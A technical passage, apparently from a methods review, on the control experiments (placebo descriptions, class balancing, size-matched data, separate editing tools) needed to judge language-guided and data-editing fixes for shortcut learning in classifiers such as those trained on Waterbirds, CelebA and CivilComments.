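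Even an irrelevant phrase makes CLIP group images that look somewhat alike, which a random split does not do, so the controls should also include placebo phrases. Shuffling the original phrases among classes works when there are many classes with different failures. For example, the 31 phrases from Lee and colleagues' ImageNet study could be shuffled so that the class "sliding door" gets "coral reef" and "flatworm" gets "car". Shuffling works badly with two classes that share a shortcut, because "water", written for landbirds, still names the background when applied to waterbirds. An irrelevant phrase such as "bird facing left" is better there. The researcher should label a small sample by hand to confirm that land backgrounds are about equally common on both sides of the split. "Reeds" or "seagull" would probably fail that check.

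A placebo phrase has to go through every step that the real phrase went through. If the system fits the real phrase's threshold to the ERM model's errors, it must fit the placebo's threshold the same way. If someone tries five real phrases and keeps the best, they should also try five placebos and keep the best.

Error-based groups show what the errors contribute with no language at all. Automatic feature reweighting (AFR) is a convenient version because it refits only the last layer. It weights each held-out example $i$ by

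$$\omega_i \propto \beta_{y_i}\, e^{-\gamma \hat p_i}$$

where $\hat p_i$ is the ERM model's probability for the correct label, $\beta_{y_i}$ is one divided by the number of held-out examples with that label, and $\gamma$ sets how strongly the weights favor hard examples. With $\gamma = 4$, an image with $\hat p = 0.1$ gets about 25 times the weight of an image of the same class with $\hat p = 0.9$.

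One placebo run is too few because placebo results vary. If the phrase's meaning makes no difference, the real run is equally likely to take any rank among 20 runs, so it has a one-in-twenty chance of beating all 19 placebos. Running that many placebos is practical when only the last layer changes. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer of large ImageNet models in minutes on a single graphics processor.

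### Simple balancing against more elaborate methods

Balancing should be a separate control because, over the years, it has often matched more complex methods. Idrissi and colleagues gave every method the same tuning budget and averaged worst-group accuracy over four benchmarks. ERM reached 73.5%, and *Just Train Twice*, which gives extra weight to the examples a first model got wrong, reached 74.1%. Sampling the classes equally often reached 76.2% without using group labels in training.

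Among the methods that used group labels in training, group DRO averaged 80.5%, and discarding examples until all groups were the same size averaged 78.8%. Group DRO's lead came entirely from MNLI. The simpler method was ahead by about 0.9 points on the other three benchmarks.

Different methods of class balancing give different results. On CivilComments, sampling the rare class more often raised worst-group accuracy by 6.2 points over ERM, but discarding common-class examples lowered it by 10.1. The control should therefore use the same balancing method as the correction. It should also use the same stopping rule, since the reweighted model's worst-group accuracy declined as training went on in Idrissi and colleagues' simulated example.

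*Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) found that refitting the last layer on class-balanced held-out data, without group labels, achieved on average 94% of DFR's performance over four datasets, compared with 76% without class balancing. Surprisingly, it helped even when the held-out data had about the same group imbalance as the training data.

In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) found that group balance in the held-out set explained the gains from last-layer retraining better than neural collapse did. Last-layer retraining improved greatly on ERM when the held-out set had better group balance than the training set, but did not improve on it when the balance was the same. When both methods had the same amount of data and the same balance, their worst-group accuracies had a correlation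 above 0.9 on Waterbirds and CivilComments. Neural collapse, in which the features of training images converge on their class average during training but the features of held-out images do not, didn't seem to occur within the usual training time on four benchmarks. Hill and colleagues conclude that class-balanced retraining and AFR work mainly by balancing the groups implicitly.

In the Waterbirds training set, waterbirds on land are 1.2% of the images and landbirds on water are 3.8%. Giving the two classes equal weight moves both groups to 2.5% of the total weight. This roughly doubles the weight of the rarest group without using any description of the background.

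A phrase like "red" has nothing to do with land, but it may raise worst-group accuracy if it happens to put more weight on waterbirds on land. When the true groups are known, researchers can check for this by computing the share of the total weight that each run gives to each group.

### *Clarify* on Waterbirds and CelebA

Lee and colleagues include more of these controls in their main results than many papers do. CelebA is a set of celebrity photographs. The task is to recognise blond hair, and the known shortcut is the person's sex. The table gives accuracy in percent for classifiers built on frozen features from a CLIP ResNet-50 network.

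| Training run | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, from earlier work | 7.9 | 93.5 | 11.9 | 94.7 |
| ERM, in-house | 63.4 | 96.0 | 31.1 | 95.4 |
| ERM, class-balanced | 48.6 | 95.2 | 65.8 | 93.4 |
| ERM, trained on whichever class has the higher loss | 55.9 | 95.8 | 56.9 | 94.1 |
| Descriptions by non-experts | 69.8 | 84.1 | 83.7 | 93.2 |
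| DFR with true group labels, in-house | 78.7 | 90.8 | 90.6 | 91.9 |
| Group DRO with true group labels, in-house | 81.3 | 88.1 | 89.2 | 91.8 |

The figures for non-experts average each participant's best phrase. The first row comes from a 2022 paper by Zhang and Ré.

On CelebA, descriptions raised worst-group accuracy by 52.6 points over in-house ERM, but class balancing alone raised it by 34.7 points, about two thirds as much. This is unsurprising because blond men are 0.9% of the training images, and equal class weights raise their share to 2.9%. At most, the remaining 17.9 points can be attributed to the descriptions.

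On Waterbirds, the conclusion depends on the ERM baseline. Descriptions gained 61.9 points over the published ERM figure but 6.4 over the in-house ERM model. They gained 21.2 points over the class-balanced run, but that run did worse than plain ERM, so it is a weak baseline here. Balancing probably made the model predict "waterbird" too often, which lowers accuracy on landbirds on water, although the table doesn't identify the worst group.

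The measured gain also depends on the baseline for ViT-L/14, a larger CLIP network. Descriptions written by an author gave 81.8% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, 15.9 points above the published ERM figure but only 2.3 above the in-house one. Lee and colleagues averaged over three seeds and give no spread for these runs, so the 2.3-point gain may be noise.

The true-label runs provide a reference point for the gains. On Waterbirds with the smaller network, the best of them was 17.9 points above in-house ERM, and non-experts' descriptions achieved about a third of that gain. On CelebA, the best was 24.8 points above class balancing, and the descriptions achieved nearly three quarters of that gain. The reference point varies between implementations. The published DFR figures for Waterbirds are 63.9% and 51.3%, far below the 78.7% that Lee and colleagues got from their own implementation.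 True labels also don't set a strict maximum, since one participant's best phrase reached 82.5%, above every true-label run in the table.

On Waterbirds, average accuracy fell from 96.0% to 84.1%, almost twice as many points as the worst group gained. The gap between average and worst-group accuracy narrowed by 18.3 points, but 11.9 of those came from the lower average. If the average weights groups by their share of the training set, as it does in Sagawa and colleagues' work, the two small groups make up only 5% of it, so accuracy on the two large groups must have fallen by about 12 points. Less reliance on the background would lower accuracy on the large groups somewhat, but so would a general decline in the model's performance. On CelebA, average accuracy fell by only 2.2 points, and class balancing alone accounts for 2.0 of them.

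Lee and colleagues report statistically significant gains on both datasets. Their test measures variation among participants, but it can't separate the effect of a phrase's meaning from the effect of the retraining that came with it.

Only seven of the participants' 26 best phrases for CelebA mention the person's sex. Others include "glasses", "smiles", "pink" and "buns". The standard deviation across participants was 3.1 points, and none of 26 values can be more than about five standard deviations from their mean. The lowest participant must therefore have scored at least about 68%, which is above the 65.8% for class balancing. So phrases with no obvious connection to the known shortcut also beat balancing.

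There are several possible reasons. Some phrases, such as "bleach blonds", describe other kinds of images that the model did get wrong. CLIP may match "glasses" mostly to men. The threshold fitted to errors may select hard images regardless of the phrase, or the divided class may have received more weight than in the class-balanced run. The last two would also improve results with a placebo, so the 17.9 points can't yet be attributed to the descriptions.

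The results on Waterbirds varied much more, with a mean of 69.8%, a standard deviation of 9.0 points and a maximum of 82.5%. If no one had scored below the ERM model's 63.4%, a standard deviation that large would require nearly everyone to have scored either 63.4% or 82.5%. Some participants' best phrases therefore almost certainly gave a worst-group accuracy no higher than the ERM model's.

### UNMASK's comparison of ways to find features

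Ravuru and Srivastava tested the content of the groups more directly. They kept the retraining recipe (DFR on BERT) fixed and changed only the method that found the features. For each feature, the recipe groups examples by label and by whether the feature is present, cuts the groups to equal size and pools them. They evaluated on CivilComments, with 16 groups formed from two labels and eight identities that a comment may mention.

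The simplest alternative picks the ten single words most strongly associated with a label, measured by pointwise mutual information (PMI). Another applies UNMASK's statistical checks to such words. A third uses a language model's proposals without checks. The figures are percentages over three seeds.

| Source of the features | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (ERM) | 58.97 ± 1.32 | 92.59 |
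| PMI words | 64.80 ± 6.91 | 90.44 |
| PMI words that pass the statistical checks | 68.19 ± 0.85 | 90.51 |
| Language model's proposals, unchecked | 65.10 ± 4.21 | 89.71 |
| Full UNMASK pipeline | 71.84 ± 1.94 | 90.99 |

The full pipeline gained 12.9 points over ERM, and using checked PMI words gained 9.2, so at most 3.65 points, or 28% of the gain, can be credited to UNMASK's richer features. The PMI words are all insults and include none of the eight identities, yet using them gained 5.8 points. Idrissi and colleagues gained a similar 6.2 points on CivilComments from class balancing alone, though they fine-tuned the whole network and defined the groups differently. The similarity is a reason to suspect balancing here too, because the DFR recipe makes toxic and non-toxic comments about equally common whatever the features are. The comparison doesn't include a class-balanced last-layer run,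 which would have tested this.

The 3.65-point difference is itself uncertain. Ravuru and Srivastava point out that the ranges of one standard deviation don't overlap, but with three seeds per row, a t-test that allows unequal variances gives a p-value of roughly 0.07. The full pipeline's row also uses only the nine features that passed a test of whether the model actually relied on them, and the paper describes no such filter for the other rows. With all ten features, the pipeline reached 70.67 ± 2.79, which overlaps with the range for checked PMI words.

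The order reversed under another recipe. A product of experts trains a small model on the suspect features alone and multiplies its probabilities with those of the main model:

$$p(y \mid x) \propto p_{\text{main}}(y \mid x)\; p_{\text{bias}}(y \mid x)$$

The main model has less to learn from examples on which the small model is already confident, so those examples count for less in training. With this recipe, the full pipeline reached 65.96% and PMI words reached 69.34%.

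The results by group explain the reversal. Compared with the average of the three simpler methods, the full pipeline was 0.12 to 6.10 points more accurate on all eight groups of non-toxic comments and 0.90 to 5.86 points less accurate on all eight groups of toxic comments. Its mean accuracy over the 16 groups was 77.64%, almost the same as ERM's 77.67%. Ravuru and Srivastava interpret this as stronger suppression of the link between identity and toxicity, but a model that answered "toxic" less often in general would show the same pattern. Accuracy on toxic comments that mention no identity would help to distinguish the two explanations, since it should fall only under the second.

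Results on inference data were similar. HANS is a test set built to catch models that answer "entailment" when two sentences share many words. In the BERT experiments with a product of experts, ERM scored 52.4% on HANS, each of the three simpler methods of finding features scored about 60.5%, and the full pipeline scored 63.8%. The simpler methods achieved about 70% of the pipeline's gain over ERM. Each was run with only one seed, while the pipeline's three seeds ranged from 37.4% to 74.7% on the part of HANS that targets word overlap. The simpler methods scored about 40% on that part, so the pipeline's worst seed scored lower than all of them.

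In another experiment, Ravuru and Srivastava came close to running a placebo correction. They retrained a sentiment classifier on film reviews, using sentiment words that the model did not exploit, according to their counterfactual test. Accuracy hardly changed, from 92.07% for ERM to 91.85% with DFR and 92.04% with a product of experts. This shows that the retraining did little harm to ordinary accuracy on data with no known shortcut, but it can't show how much a placebo would raise worst-group accuracy on data that has one.

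### Which controls published studies omit

The table summarizes the main comparisons in the two studies.

| Control | Lee and colleagues, Waterbirds and CelebA | Ravuru and Srivastava, CivilComments |
|---|---|---|
| ERM retrained in-house | Yes | Yes |
| Class balancing alone | Yes | No |
| Random groups of the same sizes | No | No |
| Shuffled or irrelevant description | No | No, but three other sources of features |
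| True group labels | Yes, in-house | Figure from earlier work only |

The missing true-label run in the second column matters because Ravuru and Srivastava say that their automatic groups match hand-labelled ones. They compare their 71.84% with 70.1% from Kirichenko and colleagues' paper, but a true-label result taken from another paper can mislead as easily as a baseline taken from one. The *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* has a better design. It runs each method that needs group labels twice, once with true labels and once with automatically discovered ones, so the difference measures how much imperfect groups hurt performance.

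Baselines also tend to be tuned less than new methods. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* takes its baselines' settings from earlier work, which saves computation but doesn't guarantee that those settings were searched as thoroughly as the new method's. According to the reproducibility study, independent benchmarks have sometimes found that ERM matches or beats the best correction methods.

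*Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) finds suspect training images without group labels, gives them more weight and raises worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8%. The gain is mostly in the two small groups, and the large groups lose only one or two points, which is consistent with the model relying less on the background. But the result comes from a single seed, and the paper acknowledges that it makes no matched comparison with other ways of inferring groups. The corrected model also scored below Idrissi and colleagues' tuned ERM model.

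The method in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* flags about twice as many images as the small groups contain, yet keeps most of the gain in worst-group accuracy. A phrase might therefore work nearly as well as an accurate one even if half the images it selects are wrong, so the gain is weak evidence that the phrase was accurate.

Part of the missing comparison may already exist for *Clarify*. Lee and colleagues retrained a model on every phrase that participants entered, including "eyes", "length of leg" and "been generated by ai" for the bird images, but they report accuracy only for each person's best phrase. Comparing worst-group accuracy between the phrases that name a background and those that don't would give a first estimate of how much a phrase's meaning affects the result. People chose those phrases while looking at errors, so deliberately irrelevant phrases would still be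 a cleaner control.

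## Controls for corrections that add or edit training data

A correction that adds edited images changes the size and class balance of the training set and introduces any marks the editing software leaves. Control runs have to separate these side effects from the effect of the edit itself.

### A two-by-two design

The design varies whether the training set grows and whether the new images break the link between the named feature and the label. Suppose an image editor copies 1,001 of the Waterbirds training images that show waterbirds on water, and replaces the water with land in the copies. The training set then has as many waterbirds on land as on water. The table gives invented results for this correction and four controls.

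| Run | Training images | Worst-group accuracy | Mean shift when the water changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change (ERM) | 4,795 | 60% | −30 points |
| Ordinary photographs: 1,001 more waterbirds, 95% of them on water | 5,796 | 67% | −30 points |
| Water-to-water edits: 1,001 copies in which lakes become oceans and oceans become lakes | 5,796 | 65% | −28 points |
| Water-to-land edits: 1,001 copies (the correction) | 5,796 | 78% | −15 points |
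| Water-to-land swap: 500 waterbirds on water give way to copies on land | 4,795 | 72% | −17 points |

The ordinary photographs add seven points without changing the model's reliance on water. This gain comes from having more data and a larger share of waterbirds, and class balancing might produce some of it. The water-to-water edits do two points worse than the photographs, perhaps because copies of birds already in the set add less variety or because the editor degrades the images.

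The most informative comparison is between the two kinds of edit, which use the same birds, labels, editor and number of images. Only one removes the water, so the 13-point difference between them measures what breaking the link contributed. The full gain is 7 − 2 + 13 = 18 points, and a comparison with ERM alone would attribute all of it to the edit. The swap gains 12 points without enlarging the training set, so the edit also works at a fixed size, although those 12 points include any effect of the editor.

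Every run should use the same total number of training steps, because a set with 21% more images takes 21% more steps per pass through the data. If the correction discards some edited images, the control images should go through the same filter. When no more labelled photographs are available, researchers can hold back part of the training set, apply the correction to the rest, and add the held-back photographs in the ordinary-photographs run.

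Another control replaces the edited images with real photographs. *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images* (2024) argues that anyone who trains on generated images should compare them with real images retrieved from the generator's own training data, and found that the retrieved images worked better. For the bird classifier, this would mean searching that data for photographs of ducks and gulls on land. If these photographs reduce reliance on water as much as the edits do, the correction works but doesn't need a generator. The comparison is impossible when the generator's training data is private or too large to download. According to the paper, generated images may still have an advantage for combinations missing from that data.

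### When extra data explains the gain

The main precedent for the ordinary-examples control comes from language inference. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, started from a dataset that other researchers had built from SNLI, a collection of 570,000 sentence pairs. Those researchers took about 1,700 SNLI examples and asked crowdworkers to make the smallest edit to either sentence that would change the correct label. The originals and edits totaled about 8,300 examples.

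Huang and colleagues trained RoBERTa on this set, on the originals alone, and on 8,300 ordinary SNLI examples. They drew the ordinary sample five times, and each round of training had 20 runs with random settings and seeds. They then tested the models on MNLI, which has the same task but takes its sentences from a wider range of texts.

| Training set | Examples | Distinct words | Distinct four-word sequences | Median accuracy on MNLI |
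|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals alone | 1,700 | 3,500 | 21,500 | Lowest |
| Originals and edits | 8,300 | 4,800 | 42,500 | Higher than originals alone |
| Ordinary SNLI examples | 8,300 | 6,200 | 60,200 | At least as high as originals and edits |

The third row shows that the same number of ordinary examples does at least as well as the counterfactually edited set. Without that row, the study would have found only that the edits improve generalization. Huang and colleagues suggest that the edits improved on the original data by adding variety to the text, since they roughly doubled the number of four-word sequences. But edited examples repeat most of their source, so the edited set had only about 70% as many such sequences as the ordinary one. Khashabi and colleagues had found something similar for yes/no reading questions, where edited data did no better than ordinary data once size and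 cost were equal.

One test appends "and false is not true" to every hypothesis, which adds a negation without changing the correct label. Models trained on the edited set did worse on this test than models trained on the originals alone or on ordinary examples. Huang and colleagues suspect that the edits strengthened a link between negation and "contradiction" that was already in the originals. This is plausible, because inserting "not" is an easy way to turn an entailment into a contradiction. All their models also scored below 3% on HANS, which tests for reliance on shared words, so neither the edits nor the ordinary data removed that shortcut.

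The result is limited evidence about language-guided correction because the crowdworkers changed the label and had no named shortcut to remove, whereas a language-guided edit changes the named feature and keeps the label. The study shows why the size-matched control is necessary, but doesn't show that targeted edits are useless. Huang and colleagues suggest that expert guidance might allow edits to target particular shortcuts.

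In *Learning What to Fail On*, a more recent study of the same task, Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues (2026) report large gains from targeted examples. They used a large language model to write new hypotheses for existing premises, and kept those that a RoBERTa classifier got wrong and whose intended label three other language models all confirmed. They then clustered these failures and trained a small program to choose which clusters to use for retraining. The clusters have no written descriptions, so the method is closely related to language-guided correction but is not an example of it.

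| Training data | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 88.48% | 54.67% |
| 685,000 generated examples that don't target the classifier's failures | 89.42% | 57.61% |
| Generated examples without the three models' check | 91.68% | 70.02% |
| Full method | 92.60% | 71.99% |

The full method gains 17.3 points on MNLI, and the untargeted set gains 2.9. But the untargeted set came from a different generator, was far larger, and replaced the original data in fine-tuning, while the full method mixed old and new data. Any of these differences could have contributed to the gap. Training on examples that skipped the check gained 15.4 points, 89% of the full method's gain. It is unclear from the description whether those examples also skipped the selection of failures. If they did, they are close to a matched control, and targeting adds about two points. A cleaner test would train on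 the same number of hypotheses from the same language model, drawn at random whether or not the classifier got them wrong.

Kazoom and colleagues also applied their method to fact-checking with two small language models. SmolLM2-360M reached 77.3% test accuracy and Qwen3-0.6B reached 78.6%, but the comparison doesn't include either model's accuracy without the correction, so the size of any gain is unknown.

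### Generated images that keep the shortcut

When a correction adds generated images, researchers also need to test the effect of generated images that don't target the shortcut. Ghosh and colleagues compared their method, ASPIRE, with two existing ways of generating training images that don't target it, one by Azizi and colleagues and one by Gowal and colleagues. The table gives worst-group accuracy for ERM with each kind of added image, and also average accuracy for Waterbirds. SpucoDogs contains photographs of big and small dogs, where indoor and outdoor backgrounds are the shortcut. Hard ImageNet has 15 classes with several shortcuts each.

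| Added images | Waterbirds | Waterbirds, average | CelebA | SpucoDogs | Hard ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.4 | 96.9 | 43.4 | 42.3 | 12.6 |
| Azizi and colleagues' method | 71.8 | 97.1 | 36.2 | 39.6 | 10.7 |
| Gowal and colleagues' method | 75.7 | 85.6 | 45.7 | 46.8 | 23.3 |
| ASPIRE | 78.7 | 89.6 | 50.5 | 51.6 | 50.1 |

Azizi and colleagues' method lowered worst-group accuracy on all four datasets. Ghosh and colleagues explain that it generates images similar to its starting images, so it reproduces the shortcut and strengthens the correlation. More data alone therefore can't explain ASPIRE's gain. But Gowal and colleagues' method, which doesn't remove any particular feature, raised worst-group accuracy on all four datasets, with gains 29% to 48% as large as ASPIRE's.

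The estimated effect of removing the shortcut depends heavily on the control. On CelebA, it is 14.3 points against the first method and 4.8 against the second. Both controls use a different generator from ASPIRE, so neither isolates the effect of the edit. A matched control would adapt ASPIRE's own generator to unedited pictures and add as many images as ASPIRE does, with the same labels.

ASPIRE also lowered average accuracy on Waterbirds by 7.3 points, more than the 4.3 points that the worst group gained. Some loss is expected when a model stops using a useful shortcut. But generated images may also be a poor substitute for Waterbirds photographs, since Gowal and colleagues' images lowered average accuracy by 11.3 points and raised worst-group accuracy by only 1.3. ASPIRE's 78.7% is also below the score of Idrissi and colleagues' tuned ERM model.

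The largest gain, 37.5 points on Hard ImageNet, is hard to interpret. Ghosh and colleagues built a test set in which half of each class's images lack the shortcut, and defined worst-group accuracy as accuracy on that half. A model that gets 12.6% of those images right can average at most 56.3% on the whole set, but the reported average is 74.3%, so the two figures must have been computed on different images or with different weights. Average accuracy also rose by 22.2 points, which suggests that much of the improvement was general.

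Ghosh and colleagues also removed parts of their method one at a time. Averaged over all datasets, worst-group accuracy was 71.8% for the full method, 70.7% without the search for misleading objects, 66.4% without the search for misleading backgrounds, and 65.8% when they trained on the edited images without generating new ones. Generating new images therefore added about six points. Their text says that the search for objects mattered more than the search for backgrounds, which contradicts these numbers. None of these runs replaced the discovered features with irrelevant ones, which would be the equivalent of a placebo phrase.

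### Descriptions of settings instead of failures

A description can also guide image editing without mentioning any failure. *Diversify Your Vision Datasets with Automatic Diffusion-Based Augmentation* (Dunlap, Umino and colleagues, 2023) introduced ALIA, which edits training images to show the same subject in other settings. According to *Controlled Training Data Generation with Diffusion Models* (2024), ALIA uses a captioning model to describe example images, and GPT-4 summarizes the captions into a list of settings that doesn't mention the class. ALIA gets no feedback from the classifier, so nothing directs it toward the features that the classifier relies on. Dunlap and colleagues tested it on wildlife photographs from new locations, on the fine-grained bird dataset CUB, and on Waterbirds. On Waterbirds, one of the settings may happen to break the link between bird type and background,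 and the gain would then come from variety, not from a diagnosis.

The comparison with simpler methods changed after publication. In the notes to their code, Dunlap and colleagues reported a bug in how they saved models during training and said they were rerunning the experiments. In the updated results, ordinary augmentation did better than ALIA on CUB, and images generated from text prompts did better than ALIA on aircraft photographs when the classifier was a ResNet-50. Both methods are easy to run as controls, and every test of an image-editing correction should include them.

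ALIA also shows why control images need to pass through the same filter as the correction. According to *Advancing Fine-Grained Classification by Structure and Subject Preserving Augmentation* (2024), ALIA scores every edited image with a classifier trained on the original data. It discards an image if the classifier's confidence in its predicted label is at least as high as its average confidence in the correct label on training images of that class. This removes edits that look too much like the original. It also favors images the classifier is unsure about, so part of any gain may come from extra weight on hard examples, as in *Just Train Twice*.

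The filter can even discard the images that are most useful for the correction. Suppose the bird classifier relies on the background and ALIA edits a photo of a duck to place it in a forest. The classifier may predict "landbird" with 99% confidence, and the filter then removes the image because it can't distinguish an edit that ruined the duck from one that exposed the shortcut.

The control images must also be edited at the same strength as the real edits. Both ALIA and Real-Guidance can use SDEdit, which adds noise to an image and then uses a generator to remove it. Real-Guidance uses a strength of 0.15, which changes little, while ALIA uses about 0.5. An "unedited" control made at 0.15 would have fewer traces of the generator than ALIA's edits, so it would underestimate the generator's own effect.

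### Retraining on text alone

A correction can add text instead of images to the training data. *Diagnosing and Rectifying Vision Models Using Language* (Zhang, HaoChen and colleagues, 2023) presented DrML, a method for classifiers that take CLIP's image vectors as input. DrML writes sentences such as "a photo of a gull in the forest" for the slices where the classifier does badly, converts them to CLIP text vectors, and continues training the classifier on those vectors.

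This can work because, in CLIP, the vector $x$ of an image and the vector $y$ of its caption differ by roughly the same offset $g$ for every pair. For a linear classifier with weights $w$,

$$w \cdot x \approx w \cdot (y + g) = w \cdot y + w \cdot g$$

If $w$ is perpendicular to $g$, the last term is zero and the text gets the same score as the image. Zhang and colleagues prove that a linear classifier trained with a regularized squared loss has this property under idealized conditions. In practice, a linear classifier's predictions from COCO photographs and from their captions agreed 96.4% of the time, compared with 86.4% for a randomly initialized classifier.

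The Waterbirds results, in percent, include two established methods and a classifier that Zhang and colleagues trained from scratch on sentences alone.

| Group | Original | DrML | Sentences only | *Just Train Twice* | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 32.3 | 55.6 | 56.4 | 58.7 | 73.7 |
| Landbirds on water | 65.2 | 82.7 | 77.5 | 74.7 | 81.6 |
| Waterbirds on water | 95.5 | 97.0 | 90.2 | 92.5 | 94.7 |
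| Landbirds on land | 99.8 | 98.9 | 94.4 | 97.6 | 94.4 |

DrML raised accuracy on both small groups and hardly changed the large ones. Answering "waterbird" more often doesn't explain this, because it would have lowered accuracy on landbirds on water. The accuracy gap between backgrounds fell from 63 to 41 points for waterbirds and from 35 to 16 for landbirds. The model probably relies less on water, but a large gap remains. Zhang and colleagues describe DrML as better than *Just Train Twice* and similar to group DRO, but that isn't true for the worst group.

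The sentences-only classifier did slightly better than DrML on waterbirds on land, although it never trained on a Waterbirds image. It still has a 34-point gap for waterbirds, so some of the difficulty must come from CLIP, the sentences or the test images. The main comparison lacks a control run on the same number of sentences about slices where the classifier already did well, such as "a photo of a gull on the ocean". This control would separate the effect of naming the failure from the effect of extra training on bird names, and it needs no new photographs or image generator.

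### Which controls the studies ran

The table covers the main comparisons in four of these studies.

| Control | Huang and colleagues | Ghosh and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Kazoom and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added data | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Same number of ordinary examples | Yes | No | No | No |
| Generated examples not aimed at the failure | Not applicable (people wrote the edits) | Yes, from other generators | No | Yes, from another generator and not matched in size |
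| Same generator with the shortcut left in place | Not applicable | No | No | Unclear |

Only the study with the negative result ran the size-matched control with ordinary data. The gains in the other studies might remain under that control, and Ghosh and colleagues' comparison with shortcut-preserving images is good evidence against the simplest version of the concern that they would disappear. But how much of each gain comes from the targeted edit is still unknown.

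### Ordinary augmentation can weaken a shortcut

Random crops, flips and blurring are so common that researchers often don't mention them, but they can reduce reliance on a shortcut that nobody has named. Shen, Bubeck and Gunasekar (2022), in *Data Augmentation as Feature Manipulation*, tested this on small photographs of cats and dogs. They added a row of random pixels to the upper half of some cat images and the lower half of some dog images, so the row's position predicted the label. The test images had no added row.

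One version of the training shifted only this row, by up to two pixels in each pass through the data. The row was at position 9 for cats and 22 for dogs, so the shifted positions never overlapped and the shortcut still predicted the label just as well. Test accuracy improved anyway. Random crops, which also move the animal, could improve it more. Shen and colleagues conclude that the shifts made the shortcut harder to learn, so the network learned more from the animals.

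Their analysis of a simple two-layer network gives an intuition, though not a formal proof, for how shortcuts are learned. Let $u$ be the direction of the shortcut in the input, $w$ the weights of one filter, and $\rho_{+}$ and $\rho_{-}$ the shares of the two classes that contain the shortcut. Early in training,

$$\frac{d}{dt}(w \cdot u) \;\propto\; (\rho_{+} - \rho_{-})\,\psi'(|w \cdot u|)$$

where $\psi'$ is the slope of the network's activation function. The shortcut grows faster the more its frequency differs between the classes. In Waterbirds, the difference for water is 90 points, and adding 1,001 waterbirds on land only halves it.

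Every run in the two-by-two design needs the same crops, flips and blurring. If only the corrected model gets them, its reliance on water may fall for a reason unrelated to the description. An image editor can have a similar effect by smoothing the waves' texture, which is one reason to measure the mean shift for the water-to-water edits instead of assuming that it equals the ERM model's.

Augmented copies also count as added data. In another experiment, Shen and colleagues kept the training set at 50,000 images and varied the mix of independent photographs and shifted or flipped copies. Once at least half were independent, a copy was almost as useful as a new photograph.

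### Edits can plant a new shortcut

Edited images carry marks of the editing, and a model can learn those marks. For example, if someone covers the people in photographs of tennis rackets with grey boxes and adds the edited photographs to the training set, every grey box appears with a racket, so the model can learn to predict a racket from a grey box instead of from a person.

Plumb and colleagues designed SPIRE to avoid this and compared it with an earlier method, QCEC, which randomly removes either the main object or the misleading one from each image. Their example has 200 images in which the two objects usually appear together.

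| Image contains | Original | After SPIRE | After QCEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racket and person | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Racket only | 10 | 90 | 55 |
| Person only | 10 | 90 | 55 |
| Neither | 90 | 90 | 110 |

After SPIRE, half of the images with a person contain a racket, and so do half of the images without a person, so the presence of a person no longer helps predict the label. After QCEC, the shares are 62% and 33%, so a model can still predict the label more accurately by detecting people.

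SPIRE reaches equal counts by making 40 edited copies in each of four ways. It removes the person from 40 copies of images with both a person and a racket, and the racket from another 40. It adds a racket to 40 copies of images with neither, and a person to another 40. Half of the 80 copies with something removed contain a racket, as do half of the 80 with something added, so the traces of editing don't predict the label.

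Equal counts alone don't guarantee this. When the two objects rarely appear together, with starting counts of 10, 90, 90 and 10, SPIRE again ends with 90 in every group. But now every image with an added object contains a racket, and no image with a removed object does. Plumb and colleagues acknowledge this. A reader who saw only the group counts would think the dataset was balanced, although 160 of its 360 images contain an editing trace that reveals the label.

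Sometimes the design can't avoid the problem. Editing a few objects can't turn a runway into a street, so in that experiment the grey boxes were as strongly correlated with the label as the airplanes had been. Plumb and colleagues usually guard against this by testing on unedited photographs. In the skin-lesion experiment they used edited test images because there were too few malignant lesions with stickers, and they warn that this may have affected some of the results.

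The same reasoning applies to the bird classifier. All 1,001 edited copies in the water-to-land correction show waterbirds, so a model could learn to associate traces of editing with waterbirds. Moving landbirds onto water as well helps, and full balance takes 3,314 of these edits. Waterbirds then make up 23% of the edited images, as in the original set, and neither the water nor the traces of editing predicts the label by itself.

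An image's background and whether it was edited can still predict the bird's class together. Among the edited images, every bird on land is a waterbird and every bird on water is a landbird, the reverse of the original photographs. A model that recognises edited images could therefore learn one rule for them and keep relying on water for real photographs. Including some water-to-water and land-to-land edits in the correction would make this harder, because the edited images would then contain all four combinations of bird and background. Researchers can also compare the mean shift on real photographs with the mean shift on edited ones. If the correction reduced reliance on the background only for edited images, the model has learned to recognise them.

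## Testing on counterfactual examples the correction never saw

A corrected classifier can learn to ignore water in edited images and still rely on it in ordinary photographs. If the test images come from the same editor as the training images, the test can't detect this.

### How a model passes a test made of its own training edits

Suppose a researcher corrects the tennis racket detector with the photographs in which grey boxes hide the people, and the model learns that a grey box means a racket. When the researcher repeats the measurement, the model still answers "racket" because it now relies on the box instead of the person. The flip rate could fall from 63% to nearly zero while the model still misses rackets in ordinary photographs without people.

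A model can pass a counterfactual test by recognising artifacts of the edits, which Plumb and colleagues call "cheating". It may also pass because it learned something true but narrow, such as that a forest doesn't rule out a waterbird, without learning the same about a meadow. Or it may have memorised the individual birds. If the correction trained on copies of 1,001 waterbirds, a test that moves those same birds to new backgrounds partly measures memorisation.

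### What has to differ between training and test

Four choices in the editing process can leak from the correction into the test. The table uses the bird classifier.

| | In the correction | In the test | What a shared choice can hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing tool | A generator repaints the background | Someone pastes a cut-out of the bird onto a photograph | The model recognises the generator's traces |
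| Type of edit | The whole background changes | Only the water disappears, or water appears behind a landbird | The model copes with one kind of change |
| Wording | "A forest" | "A dry field", "a city street" | The model has learned the scenes that one prompt produces |
| Source images | Waterbirds from the training set | Birds that no model trained on | The model remembers the birds |

For text, the equivalent of a new editing tool is a different language model or a person who rewrites the sentences.

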